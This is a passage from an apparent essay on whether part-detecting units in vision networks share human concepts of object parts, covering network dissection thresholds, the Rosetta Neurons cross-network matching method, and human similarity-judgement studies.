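Consider an illustrative unit in layer 5 of AlexNet, where neighbouring entries in a feature map correspond to points 16 pixels apart. Along a row that runs from the tip of a wing towards the fuselage, the unit has activation values of 2, 8, 10, 6 and 2, at pixels 0, 16, 32, 48 and 64. The software fills in the values between them along straight lines. One annotator ends the wing at pixel 48, where the curved panel begins, and another ends it at pixel 60, where the panel meets the fuselage. The table gives the IoU along this row:

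| Threshold | Firing area (pixels) | IoU if the wing ends at 48 | IoU if the wing ends at 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 to 60 | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| 5 | 8 to 52 | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| 7 | 13 to 44 | 0.64 | 0.51 |

At a threshold of 3, the unit's thresholded area seems to match the annotation that includes the panel, while at 5 or 7 it seems to match the one that leaves it out. We can't infer from either result which boundary the network uses, because later layers receive the activation values, not the thresholded area.

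Network dissection calculates each unit's threshold from the whole collection of images, so the edge of a unit's firing area in one image also depends on the others. Adding many photographs of aeroplanes would give a wing unit more high values and raise its threshold. The firing area would then shrink on every wing, even though the network hadn't changed. *GAN Dissection* fits a separate threshold to each concept, so the label can also influence where the unit's edge appears to be.

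### From overlap to a shared concept

"This unit overlaps the label 'wing'" is a much weaker claim than "this network shares our concept of a wing". To get from one to the other, researchers would have to establish four things:

1. Overlap above chance: the unit fires on wings more often than a unit that fires at random.
2. Agreement over all activations: the unit fires on most wings and on little else, including when its activation is weak.
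3. Agreement on borderline and unusual cases: the unit treats winglets, folded wings and tails as people do.
4. Similar use: the network uses the presence of a wing in ways that resemble how people use it.

Many units reach the first step, since even network dissection's low cut-off is well above the score of a unit that fires at random. The AP test and the experiments by Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that far fewer units match human judgments across all their activations.

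Borderline cases have had much less attention. Klotz and colleagues came close with their edited bird pictures, but they changed the pattern on the breast and did not test where the breast ends. Ordinary photographs are of limited help because they rarely show unusual cases. If 1% of the aeroplanes in a collection have folded wings, a unit could be wrong about all of them and still agree with people on the other 99%. Most photographs would not reveal whether the unit responds to wings or to any flat surface that sticks out from a long body.

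The ablation tests and the car unit that Olah and colleagues studied give some evidence that models use parts to recognise objects, as people do. People also use parts for more than recognition. Tversky and Hemenway point out that the name of a part often refers to both an appearance and a function, as "seat" refers to a flat surface and to something to sit on. Someone who sees that an aeroplane has lost a wing expects it to crash, whereas an image classifier might only become less confident that the picture shows an aeroplane, and it has no output for any further conclusion.

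People disagree about borderline cases and still share the concept of a wing, so a unit's boundaries shouldn't have to be identical to a person's. A fairer standard is that a unit should differ from people no more than people differ from one another. Applying this standard requires measuring how much annotators agree, which most studies of part detectors can't do because they compare units with a single set of labels.

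### Similar units in different networks

The best evidence for shared boundaries comes from networks that develop similar units despite different training. Dravid, Gandelsman and colleagues (2023), in *Rosetta Neurons*, searched for such units in eight networks. These included an ordinary classifier, several self-supervised networks, a version of CLIP and three image generators. The method works as follows:

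1. Produce 1,600 images with one of the generators and record all of its feature maps.
2. Run the images through another network and record its feature maps too.
3. Resize the maps to match, then calculate the correlation between each pair of units over all images and positions.
4. Keep a pair if each unit is among the other's five best matches.
5. Repeat this for the other networks, link the matches that involve the same generator unit, and group units with similar maps.

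If *a* and *b* are the two units' activation values at the same position and *ā* and *b̄* are their averages, the correlation is

*r* = Σ (*a* − *ā*)(*b* − *b̄*) ÷ √(Σ (*a* − *ā*)² × Σ (*b* − *b̄*)²)

The calculation uses no human labels and no threshold for firing, so it avoids two of the problems described above. It typically finds about 50 shared concepts, many of them object parts. Dravid and colleagues suggest that some visual concepts are inherent in the natural world, so different networks learn them regardless of task or design. If so, people and networks may divide objects in similar ways because they learn from the same world.

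The number of matches is weak evidence by itself, because pairs can match by chance. Suppose two networks have 1,000 units each, and the million correlations between them are random numbers. Two units are each other's best match if their correlation is the highest of the 1,999 that involve either unit. About 500 pairs would qualify, and more would if the top five matches counted. The method sets no minimum correlation to exclude such pairs.

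Experiments with the matched units are more convincing. Dravid and colleagues used a generator to reconstruct 5,000 ImageNet photographs, with and without guidance from the matches. Guidance raised average pixel accuracy from 13.99 to 15.42 decibels, or roughly 28% less squared error. They also used matched units for features such as noses and ears to transfer the poses of dogs in photographs to generated cats. The generator had trained only on cats, so these units correspond across species as well as across networks.

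The similarity could still come from shared training data, since six of the eight networks had trained on ImageNet. The shared units for the ImageNet class "tench", a type of fish, include some for a person's head, hand and shirt, probably because many of the photographs show someone holding the fish.

CLIP and the cat generator were trained on other collections, so ImageNet can't explain every match. But photographs in different collections can follow the same conventions. If most photographs of aeroplanes show the engines attached to the wings, networks trained on separate collections could all learn a unit that fires on both together. These units would match, even though people regard the wing and the engine as separate parts. Agreement between networks is therefore evidence that they learn similar boundaries, but not that people draw the same ones.

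The shared units also include several for contours, shading and skin tone, which are not parts. One unit appeared to respond to a hat, but when Dravid and colleagues generated images that activated it, they found that it responded to the colour red. Units in two networks can therefore match even when the obvious label for them is wrong.

A later study, *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026), looks for such units in models of different sizes. Its vision examples compare diffusion models with versions of CLIP at four sizes, and show the images that activate the matched units most strongly. These images can show that two units respond to similar things, but they are poor evidence of whether the units mark the same boundaries, for the same reasons as in the naming test.

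### Comparing similarity judgements

Other researchers compare networks directly with people using similarity judgements. For example, people might pick the odd one out of three images, and the researchers would check whether the network's activations lead to the same choice. *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature* in 2025) aims to bring networks closer to human judgements at several levels of abstraction. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (2026) continues this work by taking context into account.

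Tversky and Hemenway distinguish a taxonomy, which organises kinds of things by level of abstraction (airliner, aeroplane, vehicle), from a partonomy, which divides a thing into its parts. A network could agree with people that an airliner resembles a warplane more than a bus, and still treat the airliner's wing and engine as one region. Judgements about whole images don't test for this. A similarity study would have to ask people about the parts themselves, such as whether a winglet is more like the rest of the wing or a tail fin, and compare their answers with the network's activations at those positions.
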